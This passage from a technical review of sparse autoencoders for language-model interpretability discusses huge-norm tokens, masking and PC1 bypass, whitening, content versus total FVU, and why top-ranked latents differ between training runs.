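At layer 30, by contrast, with PC1 removed, the SAE with 50 active latents leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained on all tokens and 31 percent on ordinary tokens, so it reconstructs the huge-norm tokens about as well as the others. The most likely explanation is that it was trained on them. Their norms at this layer are 10 to 20 times the median, which may be below the Qwen team's cutoff. If so, two SAEs from the same suite, for the same model and with the same stated filter, need different masks. Developers can prevent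 confusion about which mask to use by publishing the numerical cutoff for each layer.

When the norm cutoff is not reported, a user can estimate it by running the SAE on a sample of tokens and plotting each token's reconstruction error, divided by its squared activation norm, against that norm. A sharp rise in relative error at some norm suggests that the training data excluded tokens above it.

### Using an SAE that skipped some tokens

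These results suggest a simple rule: wherever the training data left out a token, leave the language model's own activation in place. For a token t with activation xₜ and reconstruction x̂ₜ,

output at t = x̂ₜ if the training rule would have kept t, and xₜ if it would have dropped t

The mask has to follow the original training rule exactly, including the BOS setting and the saved cutoff. It should come from a run of the language model without interventions, because an edit at an earlier layer can change the norms.

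Delisle and Tan did not measure the spliced loss of their filtered SAEs with this rule. Those SAEs were slightly better than the unfiltered ones on ordinary tokens in three of the four models, so the rule should recover most of the lost performance in those models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, some of the drop in performance would probably remain.

Evaluating an SAE requires two decisions about excluded tokens. The first is whether they count towards the score. Lieberum and colleagues scored their SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each and left special tokens out of the averages. The second is whether the model receives the original activation or the reconstruction at BOS, which can change the loss on every later token that attends to BOS. A report of spliced loss should give both choices and the percentage of tokens that kept their original activation. Those tokens add no reconstruction error,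 so leaving more activations unreplaced makes any SAE look better.

Steering means changing a latent's activation to influence the model's output. One way to do it is to replace the model's activation with an edited reconstruction, which brings in all of the SAE's errors. Delisle and Tan avoided this in one of their experiments by adding only the change to the model's own activation:

new xₜ = xₜ + λ × (sum over the chosen latents of the change in activation × the decoder direction)

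where λ sets the strength of the edit. This leaves the reconstruction error where it was, but the latent activations at excluded tokens are still unreliable. The edit should therefore skip those tokens.

A similar problem arises in tracing circuits, where researchers work out which latents affect which others across layers. Excluded tokens should appear in the circuit as fixed inputs, with no latents of their own. Many attention heads attend to these tokens, so part of the circuit will lead back to a vector that the SAE does not explain. If BOS is the only excluded token, little is lost, because its vector is the same for every text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the positions of some huge-norm tokens depend on the text, and a circuit that treats these tokens as fixed will omit that dependence.

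Researchers should also apply the mask when they collect each latent's strongest activations to interpret it. Otherwise, some tokens can fill the lists for many unrelated latents simply because their vectors have huge norms.

### Special tokens in instruction-tuned models

Excluding every special token is riskier in a model trained to hold conversations. Its input contains template tokens that mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends, and some of them may carry information about the conversation. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, describes a benchmark analysis that uses the latents at the last token of each question. If that token were a template token and the SAE had never trained on template tokens, the latents would mean little.

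*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for these models called Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST). Most SAE projects join documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length blocks. FAST instead puts each dialogue into the model's chat template and processes it separately. Li and colleagues compared SAEs for Llama and Qwen models trained on about 41 million tokens of general text in blocks, dialogues joined into blocks, or separate dialogues.

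The largest differences were on special tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an SAE with an L1 penalty had a mean squared error of 36.7 when trained on general text, 2.8 when trained on joined dialogues and 1.6 when trained with FAST. These figures are converted from the logarithms that Li and colleagues report. Switching from general text to dialogues reduced the error 13-fold, and separating the dialogues reduced it another 1.8-fold. The gain across all tokens was smaller. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FAST's error was 16 percent lower than with general text and 2 percent lower than with joined dialogues.

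FAST also produced latents that were easier to interpret. GPT-4o rated each latent from one to five, based on the five contexts that activated it most strongly. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1 percent of FAST's latents scored four or five, compared with 7.0 percent for training on general text and 10.2 percent for training on joined dialogues. In a steering test on 1,010 instructions, Li and colleagues amplified latents associated with special tokens. Moderate amplification improved the responses, but strong amplification made them repetitive.

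These results show that an SAE for a chat model should be trained on chat data, but they are weaker evidence against excluding special tokens. To settle that question, one of the three training sets would have had to consist of dialogues with the special tokens removed, and none did. The SAEs trained on general text had probably seen few or no chat markers, so their large errors on those markers are another example of failure on unfamiliar vectors. Leaving the original activations in place at those tokens would have avoided much of the damage.

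The error on special tokens may also depend heavily on the first one. In Qwen's chat format, a dialogue begins with a marker that opens a turn, and the marker's activation there is likely to have a huge norm. The error measure is not scaled by the norm, so a poor reconstruction of that one marker could outweigh the errors on all the other special tokens. FAST's training data has such a marker at the start of every dialogue, while a block of 2,048 tokens has only one first position. Some of FAST's advantage on special tokens may therefore come from training on more of these high-norm activations.

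Li and colleagues explain the improvement differently. They argue that joined blocks add noise to training because their tokens can attend to unrelated earlier text. To test this, they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each dialogue and found that the training signal became noisier. But the added text also takes over the first position, so the experiment changes both which token has the spike and what the dialogue can attend to.

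For a chat model, the norm rule works better than excluding all special tokens. It removes the opening marker if its norm is huge and keeps later markers with ordinary norms, even when they are the same token as the opening one. The training data should then contain dialogues in the template the model will see in use, so the SAE has enough examples of those later markers to learn from.

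## Keeping the tokens and changing the preprocessing or the objective

An SAE that skipped huge-norm tokens in training needs the same mask whenever anyone uses it. The alternative is to train on every token and limit the influence of the large vectors, either by preprocessing the activations or by changing the SAE itself. Total FVU is a poor way to compare these methods, because it mostly measures how well each one reproduces the spike. Delisle and Tan therefore also compute the content FVU, which leaves PC1 out of both the errors and the activations:

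content FVU = (mean of ‖Q(x − x̂)‖²) / (mean of ‖Q(x − x̄)‖²)

where Q subtracts a vector's component along PC1.

### Rescaling the activations

The simplest preprocessing divides every activation by one constant, the root mean square norm:

x′ = x / σ, with σ = √(mean of ‖x‖²)

Gemma Scope uses this scaling. It divides the squared error on every token by the same σ², so huge-norm tokens keep their relative weight in the loss. It does change the balance between the error and any L1 penalty, because latent activations shrink only by σ. A penalty constant of λ on the raw activations therefore corresponds to λ/σ on the scaled ones. Without scaling, a layer with larger activations needs a larger λ to reach the same sparsity, so scaling can let similar settings work at many layers. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) gives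 this as one reason for using it on DINOv2.

Huge-norm tokens also inflate σ if they are included in its calculation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's figures imply a σ of about 2,000 for centred activations. Dividing by σ would shrink the variation of ordinary tokens outside PC1 to about 0.03, and a learning rate tuned on another model might not suit variation that small. Computing σ from only the ordinary tokens avoids this, even if the SAE trains on all tokens.

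Per-token normalisation gives each vector its own constant. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues subtracted the average m of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divided by the length of the result:

x̃ = (x − m) / ‖x − m‖

After normalisation, the loss on a token is its squared error divided by its squared norm, so a token with a huge norm counts about as much as any other. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the content FVU was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the normalised units.

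Equal weighting did not improve reconstruction in their own small-scale tests. They centred the activations on the training mean, divided each by its norm, and saved the norm to restore the scale afterwards. This raised the content FVU by 1 percent in GPT-2 and made almost no difference in Pythia-1.4B. A variant that also subtracts the coordinate average, as OpenAI's does, slightly helped Gemma-2-2B but raised the content FVU in Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.32 to 0.47.

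The increase may come from the step that restores the scale, which multiplies each squared error by the token's squared norm. Qwen's huge-norm tokens lie about 15,000 units from the mean. An extra squared error of less than 0.02 percent of their squared length would explain the whole increase but barely change the normalised loss. Per-token normalisation is therefore risky if the SAE's output is fed back into the model at those positions.

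Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. It expresses each centred activation in principal components and divides each component by roughly its standard deviation:

yᵢ = vᵢ · (x − μ) / √(λᵢ + ε)

Here μ is the training mean, vᵢ is the i-th principal component and λᵢ is the variance along it (not the penalty constant). The small number ε prevents the division from magnifying directions that hardly vary. Training on y weights the squared error along each component by 1/(λᵢ + ε), so errors along PC1 add very little to the loss.

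Delisle and Tan set ε to one ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1, which makes ε about 400 in Qwen. The other directions have an average variance of only about 1.3, so ε is much larger than λᵢ for nearly all of them, and whitening barely changes their sizes relative to each other. Whitening Qwen mainly shrinks PC1 by a factor of about 100 relative to everything else. In GPT-2, ε is only about twice the average variance outside PC1, so whitening also changes the relative sizes of the other directions.

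### Changing the encoder, the bias or the dictionary

A standard encoder scores each latent with an inner product, which grows with the input's norm, whereas the model's own blocks respond mostly to direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the norms of random pairs of activations, and found that swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much. They replaced the inner product with a score based on the cosine of the angle:

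scoreᵢ = e^g ‖x − c‖^a cos(x − c, wᵢ) + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is the encoder direction, c is the decoder's offset, and g, a and bᵢ are learned. The score is an inner product up to a constant factor when a = 1, and it does not depend on the norm when a = 0. When all latents shared a single exponent a, it started at 0 and settled at about 0.26, so a vector 100 times as long scored only about 3.3 times as high. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

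Naihin and Stambler tested the method on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 500 million tokens and 65,536 latents. The standard and cosine SAEs all explained about 77 percent of the variance. They differed in sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier on a few latents to detect a labelled concept. With one latent per concept, average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 66.7 percent to 81.3 percent with separate exponents. Much of the gap came from latents that the standard SAE never learned. Standard latents with no counterpart in the cosine SAE fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms as on the quarter with the smallest.

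The improvement did not extend to every measure. The standard SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment, and a language model judged about a fifth of each encoder's latents interpretable. The reconstruction results on large vectors are hard to interpret. In the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard SAE's outputs were 9.5 times as long as its inputs, and its variance explained was −184, where 1 is perfect. That is inconsistent with its overall variance explained of 77 percent unless the two figures use different tokens or averaging methods. Tokens with huge norms may have caused the extreme value, but the better probing results do not depend on it.

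Cosine scoring does not change the squared-error loss, so the spike still dominates training. Naihin and Stambler reweighted the loss to equalise gradients across norms, but the probing gap barely narrowed. This suggests that per-token normalisation would not produce a similar benefit through its effect on the loss alone, and that its effect on the encoder would also have to contribute.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, add a learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary to the decoder's output:

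x̂ = Dz + c + L(t)

where L(t) is the vector stored for token t. Their aim was to free latents from reconstructing common words. In one GPT-2 SAE, they estimated that 35 to 45 percent of latents did mainly that. With the added vectors, GPT-2 SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active latents. In a smaller test on layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, splicing in the SAE raised the model's loss by 4.5 percent instead of 7.6 percent.

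Dooms and Wilhelm did not test their method on huge-norm tokens, but judging from its formula, it would help with BOS. BOS always has the same vector at the start of a text, so L(BOS) could store the whole spike. The method would work poorly for periods in LLaMA2-7B, because the huge first period and the ordinary later ones share one entry. The encoder also receives the full activation, so a spike can activate unrelated latents even when L(t) already accounts for it.

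Training a separate dictionary on huge-norm tokens is the most complete way to isolate them. Varma and colleagues did this for the 2.37 percent of image patches with the largest norms at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, dividing each group of tokens by its own σ. Each SAE minimises the usual loss on its own group, so the large vectors contribute nothing to the ordinary dictionary's loss. Many of the latents for these patches responded to texture and background. Switching off the five most active lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by only 0.31 percent.

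Varma and colleagues used the separate dictionary to study the outlier patches, so their work doesn't show whether it improves reconstruction of the other patches. If BOS is a language model's only huge-norm token, a separate dictionary is unnecessary because one stored vector can represent BOS. A separate dictionary makes more sense for a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, whose huge-norm tokens also differ from one another outside PC1.

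### Taking PC1 around the SAE

PC1 bypass removes the shared direction from the SAE's input and restores it at the output, so it keeps every token without asking the dictionary to represent the spike. Delisle and Tan do this in four steps:

1. Compute the mean activation μ and the unit vector v along PC1 from the training data.
2. For each activation x, compute its coefficient along PC1, p = v · (x − μ).
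3. Train the SAE to reconstruct x − μ − pv, using the usual loss and sparsity rule.
4. Add μ and pv to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

The coefficient p is exact, so the model receives the spike that its attention sinks depend on. The loss covers only the remaining activation. Unlike a filtered SAE, this one trains on every kind of token and needs no mask. But p is an extra number on every token, and it can be positive or negative, so the SAE effectively has one dense component that its dictionary does not explain.

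Bypass lowered the content FVU in all nine models where Delisle and Tan measured it on held-out text, by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, 4.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 0.8 and 2.2 percent in the other seven. Bypass also reduced the rise in the model's loss after splicing, by 44 percent in Qwen and by 0.6 to 10.6 percent in the others. Removing a random direction from DINOv2's activations instead of PC1 gave no improvement, so the benefit does not come simply from carrying an extra number.

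That extra number gives bypass a slightly larger budget. Reducing k from 64 to 63 corrects for this, and the table compares the methods on that basis where possible, using Delisle and Tan's averages over three seeds. Unit-norm scaling also stores one number per token beyond its 64 latents, and coordinate normalisation stores two.

| Method | GPT-2, content FVU | Pythia-1.4B, content FVU | Gemma-2-2B, content FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU | Qwen, total FVU | Qwen, spliced loss |
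|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1365 | 0.2214 | 0.1975 | 0.3233 | 0.00040 | 2.505 |
| Unit norm | 0.1380 | 0.2215 | – | – | – | – |
| Coordinate normalisation | 0.1382 | 0.2217 | 0.1950 | 0.4744 | 0.00059 | 2.656 |
| Whitening | 0.1343 | 0.2183 | 0.1999 | 0.1960 | 0.00096 | 2.465 |
| PC1 bypass, k = 63 | 0.1343 | 0.2188 | 0.1952 | 0.2018 | 0.00025 | 2.465 |

In Qwen, whitening lowers the content FVU by 39 percent and bypass lowers it by 38 percent. Whitening also multiplies the total FVU by 2.4, because about three quarters of its remaining error lies along PC1, where training barely penalised it. The two methods still give the same spliced loss. The extra error is a tiny fraction of the spike's size, and an error that small evidently has little effect on the model.

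In this comparison on GPT-2, neither bypass nor whitening improved the spliced loss, which was 4.114 for the standard SAE, 4.116 with bypass and 4.136 with whitening. Combining bypass with coordinate normalisation was worse still, with a content FVU of 0.1465.

Much of the Qwen gain comes from the huge-norm tokens. On tokens below the norm cutoff, bypass reduces the content FVU by 15 percent, from 0.278 to 0.236. Part of that reduction probably comes from removing the constant offset that Qwen's training mean introduces, since that offset lies along PC1. Centring on the mean of the ordinary tokens might achieve some of the same improvement without bypass.

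The evidence for bypass comes from one recent preprint. Its SAEs had 2,048 to 32,768 latents and trained on 5 million tokens of WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The cosine experiment used 100 times as many tokens. Larger runs could show smaller gains in Qwen if the standard SAE eventually learns the offset.

Bypass more consistently increases the share of important latents that recur across training runs. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, the share of the 50 most important latents that had a close match in another run rose from 5.5 to 73 percent with bypass. In Qwen, it rose from 6 to 99.5 percent. Removing further principal components from Pythia-160M increased the share only slightly more, so one direction was responsible for most of the mismatch between runs in that model.

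The effect on interpretability varied between models. One language model wrote a description of each top latent, and another used the description to predict where the latent would fire. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. With Qwen writing and Mistral predicting, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 for Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score may have fallen because its standard ranking includes more latents that fire only at BOS, which are easy to describe. In sparse probing with 20 latents, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

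### Penalising large activations

A smaller change to a TopK SAE is to keep PC1 in the input and add the baseline SAE's L1 penalty, β‖z‖₁, to the loss. TopK alone limits only how many latents fire, so it does not favor one latent along PC1 over several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. The L1 penalty is larger for the several latents. If they point at an angle θ to PC1, their activations must sum to 1/cos θ times the activation of one aligned latent, which is twice as much at 60 degrees.

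Delisle and Tan tested four values of β on GPT-2 with five seeds each. As β rose from 0 to 0.3, agreement between runs on the top 50 latents rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the content FVU from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

The penalty did not remove the spike from the dictionary. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 grew from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73 percent of the top 50. However, different runs now found similar ones. Using the penalty and bypass together gave 94.8 percent agreement and a content FVU of 0.1366, slightly better than the penalty alone.

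β needs a separate sweep for each model. In Pythia-1.4B, β = 0.1 was enough for 94 percent agreement with no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 10 gave 98 percent agreement but reduced L0 to about 8 and more than doubled the content FVU to 0.54, so high agreement does not establish that an SAE is good. In another set of GPT-2 runs, which limited the size of each gradient update, even β = 0.3 left almost no latents firing. Delisle and Tan do not give a cause. If the activations are divided by σ, β has to be divided by σ as well.

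The same pattern appears across whole training objectives. The table shows the percentage of top-50 latents that Delisle and Tan could match in another run. Their JumpReLU SAEs use scheduled thresholds instead of learned ones.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
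| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |

ReLU with L1 reached 95 to 100 percent agreement across all eight models. Gated SAEs help explain why, because their penalty affects whether a latent fires but gives no gradient to the parameters that only set its strength. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty (β = 0.1) that updated only those parameters in GPT-2, agreement rose from 11 to 89 percent. Applying the added penalty only through the encoder, which affects both firing and strength, left agreement at 10 percent. The high agreement therefore seems to come from penalising activation strength rather than from using ReLU.

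This is not enough reason to return to ReLU with L1. The L1 penalty shrinks activations that should be strong, and Delisle and Tan do not report reconstruction error for these SAEs, so their agreement may come with worse reconstruction. The advantage of a small penalty on a TopK SAE is that it is known to barely worsen reconstruction in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

Another approach is to initialize one latent's decoder direction along PC1 and then train as usual. In ten GPT-2 runs, this raised agreement from 5.5 to 68 percent and cut the typical number of latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 from 65 to one. But it raised the content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165. The number of latents that ever fired fell from 2,864 to 2,106, which may explain the worse reconstruction, since an SAE with half the usual width had a similar problem. Keeping the direction fixed throughout training was worse on both counts.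 Bypass lowered the content FVU to 0.144 in the same experiment and kept all 3,072 latents in use, so it is the better way to give PC1 its own component.

### Choosing a method

The simplest option for models like Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, where the huge-norm token has the same vector in every text, is to drop that token and keep its original activation. The same approach can work at GPT-2's first position, although the token there varies. Bypass is useful if the SAE must run at every position without a mask, but it will probably improve reconstruction by only a few percent.

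Bypass is the best starting point for Qwen-2.5-7B and similar models, where the positions of huge-norm tokens depend on the text. The baseline should be a standard SAE centred on the mean of the ordinary tokens, to show whether bypass helps beyond removing the offset. Whitening is a reasonable alternative when the exact size of the spike does not matter. The Pythia models also have huge-norm tokens later in the text, but bypass improved their reconstruction only slightly, so the stronger reason to use it there is better agreement between runs.

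Gemma 2 needs less intervention, and excluding BOS and dividing by a fixed scalar should be enough for most purposes, since bypassing PC1 lowered the content FVU by only about 1 percent. Without BOS, PC1 describes variation within the text, so bypassing it would remove part of what the SAE is supposed to explain. The same applies to layers without a spike. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11 percent of the variance, bypass reduced top-50 agreement from 96 to 92 percent.

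A TopK SAE whose latents will be ranked by importance should also have a small magnitude penalty, with its weight chosen by comparing L0 and content FVU at several values. If the goal is to find single latents that detect concepts, cosine scoring is worth testing against the standard encoder on the same model and tasks.

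## Reporting reconstruction and ranking latents without being misled

In a model with huge-norm tokens, an SAE can reach a near-perfect total FVU just by reconstructing PC1 well, even if it misses much of the variation that depends on the text. PC1 also distorts rankings of latents by importance. In several models, most of the top-ranked latents represent parts of PC1, and another training run would have divided PC1 among latents differently.

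### Splitting the FVU along PC1

Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error on one token and v the unit vector along PC1. The part of e along v is at right angles to the remainder Qe, so by Pythagoras's theorem

‖e‖² = (v · e)² + ‖Qe‖²

The token's distance from the mean splits the same way. Let w be PC1's share of the variance among the tokens being scored. Averaging over those tokens and dividing by their total variance gives

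total FVU = w × (PC1 FVU) + (1 − w) × (content FVU)

where PC1 FVU is the squared error along v divided by the variance along v. This identity is exact. An SAE that trained on huge-norm tokens usually reconstructs PC1 very accurately. The PC1 term is then negligible, which leaves

content FVU ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

In the nine models Delisle and Tan measured, error along PC1 was less than 0.3 percent of the total error, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent.

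Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case, with PC1 holding 99.888 percent of its variance and all other directions sharing the remaining 0.112 percent. The standard SAEs have a total FVU of 0.00037, so they explain 99.96 percent of the variance. Copying the PC1 coordinate and using the mean for every other direction would already explain 99.89 percent. Outside PC1, the SAEs miss about a third of the variance (0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33).

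The table shows Delisle and Tan's results for five of the nine models. They measured FVU on 200,000 held-out tokens and, on a separate sample, the rise in loss after splicing.

| Model | PC1 share (%) | Total FVU | Content FVU | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
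| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Qwen has the lowest total FVU of the nine models but the highest content FVU. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU and a content FVU in the middle of the range.

An SAE with a content FVU of 0.33 may still have learned a good deal. Delisle and Tan compared the SAE with a simpler method that keeps the 64 largest principal components on each token, not counting PC1. On the same data, the simpler method left 47 percent of Qwen's content variance unexplained, while the SAE left 32 percent. In GPT-2, the simpler method left 36 percent unexplained and the SAE left 14 percent.

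Content FVU also can't replace the spliced loss. Qwen has a higher content FVU than Pythia-6.9B, yet splicing raises Qwen's loss by only half as much. Some directions affect the model's predictions more than others, but content FVU weights them only by their variance.

The approximation fails when an SAE reconstructs PC1 badly, as with the Qwen-Scope SAEs, which were not trained on tokens with extreme norms. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, with all tokens included, 1 / (1 − w) is about 345, but the measured ratio of content FVU to total FVU is 175 for the SAE with 50 active latents, because about half of that SAE's error lies along PC1. Computing content FVU directly is safer and takes only one extra projection per token.

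Removing PC1 does not make all tokens count equally, either. In Qwen-2.5-7B, huge-norm tokens are 1.9 percent of the sample, but Delisle and Tan's figures imply that they contribute about 26 percent of the error outside PC1. A median avoids this problem. For each token, compute

‖Q(x − x̂)‖² / ‖Q(x − x̄)‖²

and report the median over tokens. A few percent of tokens with extreme errors barely change it, so it describes the reconstruction of a typical token. The mean is still needed, because a median would not reveal an SAE that fails badly on a small group of tokens.

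### How the choice of tokens changes the score

An SAE's FVU can vary widely between samples of text. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32, for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, on chunks of three lengths. The longest chunks were made by joining several documents.

| Chunk length | Tokens scored | PC1 share (%) | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6 | 0.024 | 0.194 |
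| 128 | Without first position | 80.0 | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 66.6 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | Without first position | 55.0 | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0 | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| 2,049 | Without end-of-sequence tokens | 31.6 | 0.122 | 0.178 |

Total FVU varies fivefold although the weights never change, but content FVU stays between 0.178 and 0.203. Nearly all the variation in total FVU comes from the factor 1 − w, which grows as huge-norm tokens make up less of the sample.

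A difference in chunk length can reverse a comparison between two SAEs. Suppose a rival SAE had a content FVU 1.5 times the released SAE's. On 128-token chunks, the rival's total FVU would be about 0.036. That is less than a third of the released SAE's published score of 0.119 on 2,049-token chunks, so the rival would look better even though it reconstructs content worse.

Image models show the same pattern. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports FVU separately for outlier tokens and for all tokens in twelve image encoders. FVU was lower on the outliers in every encoder. In DINOv2-B, for example, it was 0.001 on outliers and 0.039 overall.

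Comparisons between language models or between image models can mislead for the same reason. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the standard DINOv2 and on a version with registers, which are extra tokens that absorb the outliers. Total FVU was 0.013 for the standard model and 0.428 with registers, a 33-fold difference, while content FVU rose only from 0.34 to 0.44. A reader who saw only total FVU would conclude that removing a model's outliers makes SAEs trained on it far worse.

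### Formulas that share a name

"Variance explained" does not always refer to the same calculation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it using the variance of the error instead of the mean squared error:

1 − (sum over coordinates of Var(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)) / (sum over coordinates of Var(xᵢ))

The mean squared error equals this variance plus the squared length of the average error. An SAE whose output was wrong by the same vector on every token would therefore score a perfect 1 under this formula. Such errors are a realistic concern, since ordinary tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B have a constant offset.

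A score for a subset of tokens is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the variance it was divided by. Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE scores 0.77 overall but −184 on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. They attribute the gap to the denominator, since the error in each quarter is divided by the variance within that quarter. This can explain the whole gap only if the variance within the top quarter is less than about 0.5 percent of the overall variance, because otherwise that quarter alone would contribute more error than an overall score of 0.77 allows.

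### Content-to-total ratios for released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for publicly released SAEs. They used 128-token chunks for every suite except Pythia, whose figure below comes from the 2,049-token chunks.

| Suite | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
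| Pythia-160M | 1.49 | one SAE |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 | 4–220 |

When the ratio is near 1, total FVU fairly represents the error outside PC1 on those tokens, but the SAE can still be poor. One Llama Scope SAE at layer 27 has a ratio of 1.06 and leaves 44 percent of the content variance unexplained, while a Gemma Scope 2 SAE at layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B has a ratio of 2.1 and leaves only 11 percent unexplained.

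The ratio depends mainly on the activations and very little on the SAE. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, four Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths and sparsities have total FVUs from 0.146 to 0.249, but all four have a ratio of 1.555. By the approximation above, PC1's share is about 36 percent. Preprocessing can change the ratio greatly. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs have a ratio near 1 only in normalised units.

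The median for Gemma Scope doesn't show how much total and content FVU differ at layer 21, which matters when choosing which layer to study. Two Gemma-2-9B SAEs, each with 16,000 latents and similar L0, have total FVUs of 0.228 at layer 9 and 0.181 at layer 21, so the later layer seems easier to reconstruct. Their content FVUs are 0.236 and 0.282, so by that measure the later layer is harder to reconstruct.

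Neither order is automatically right. Gemma Scope excluded special tokens from training, and Delisle and Tan's evaluation followed its conventions, so PC1 at layer 21 may describe real variation within the text. If it does, removing PC1 discards something the SAE is supposed to explain. Reporting both FVUs, along with PC1's share of the variance, lets readers decide which FVU is relevant.

### Why the top-ranked latents change between runs

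Researchers often rank latents by ablation. They set each latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, one at a time, and measure how much the language model's loss rises. The highest-ranked latents then become candidates for circuits or steering.

Some disagreement between training runs is normal. Often fewer than half of an SAE's latents stay the same when the random seed changes, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents that rarely reappear still concentrate in subspaces that do reappear, and that stable latents carry most of the signal. The most important latents should therefore be the most stable.

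Delisle and Tan found the opposite in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other SAE. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The problem is confined to the top of the list. In GPT-2, only 5.5 percent of the top 50 latents recurred, compared with 60 percent of the top 300 and 47 percent of the whole dictionary. Latents partly aligned with PC1 cause the problem. Each model has between 38 and 106 of these, about 1 percent of its working latents, and at most 2.6 percent of them recur.

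A small example shows why they rank so highly. Suppose that the SAE has to reconstruct a spike of size a along v, and that u is any direction at right angles to v. Two latents can do it with the decoder directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

if each fires with strength a / (2 cos θ). The components along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of a², the size of the missing spike. Removing only d₁ leaves

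a² / (4 cos² θ)

At θ = 80 degrees, this is 8.3a². Deleting one latent causes eight times as much reconstruction error as deleting both, and 97 percent of that error lies along u, a direction unrelated to the spike. The TopK loss is zero for any u, so another training run can arrive at a different u, and its latents will not match those from the first run.

To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only part of each top-50 latent's contribution. In GPT-2, removing the part outside PC1 reproduced 97.5 percent of the summed rise in loss, while removing the part along PC1 reproduced about 1 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 92 and 5 percent.

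Removing Qwen's top 50 latents all at once gave a different result. Removing their whole contributions raised the loss by 5.65 nats, removing only the parts along PC1 raised it by 4.43, and removing only the parts outside PC1 raised it by 1.98. This is expected if the latents partly cancel one another. As a group, they supply a spike that the model depends on, but the effect of deleting just one comes mostly from disrupting the cancellation.

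### Excluding latents aligned with PC1

The simplest remedy is to leave the SAE unchanged and drop a latent from the ranking if the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1 is at least 0.01. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, this removed 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the working latents. The table shows the percentage of latents that recurred in another run. It includes a version of the ranking that replaces activations instead of setting them to zero.

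| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50, set to zero | Top 50, resampled | Top 50, aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 83.0 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 50.5 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 27.5 | 90.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 52.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 |

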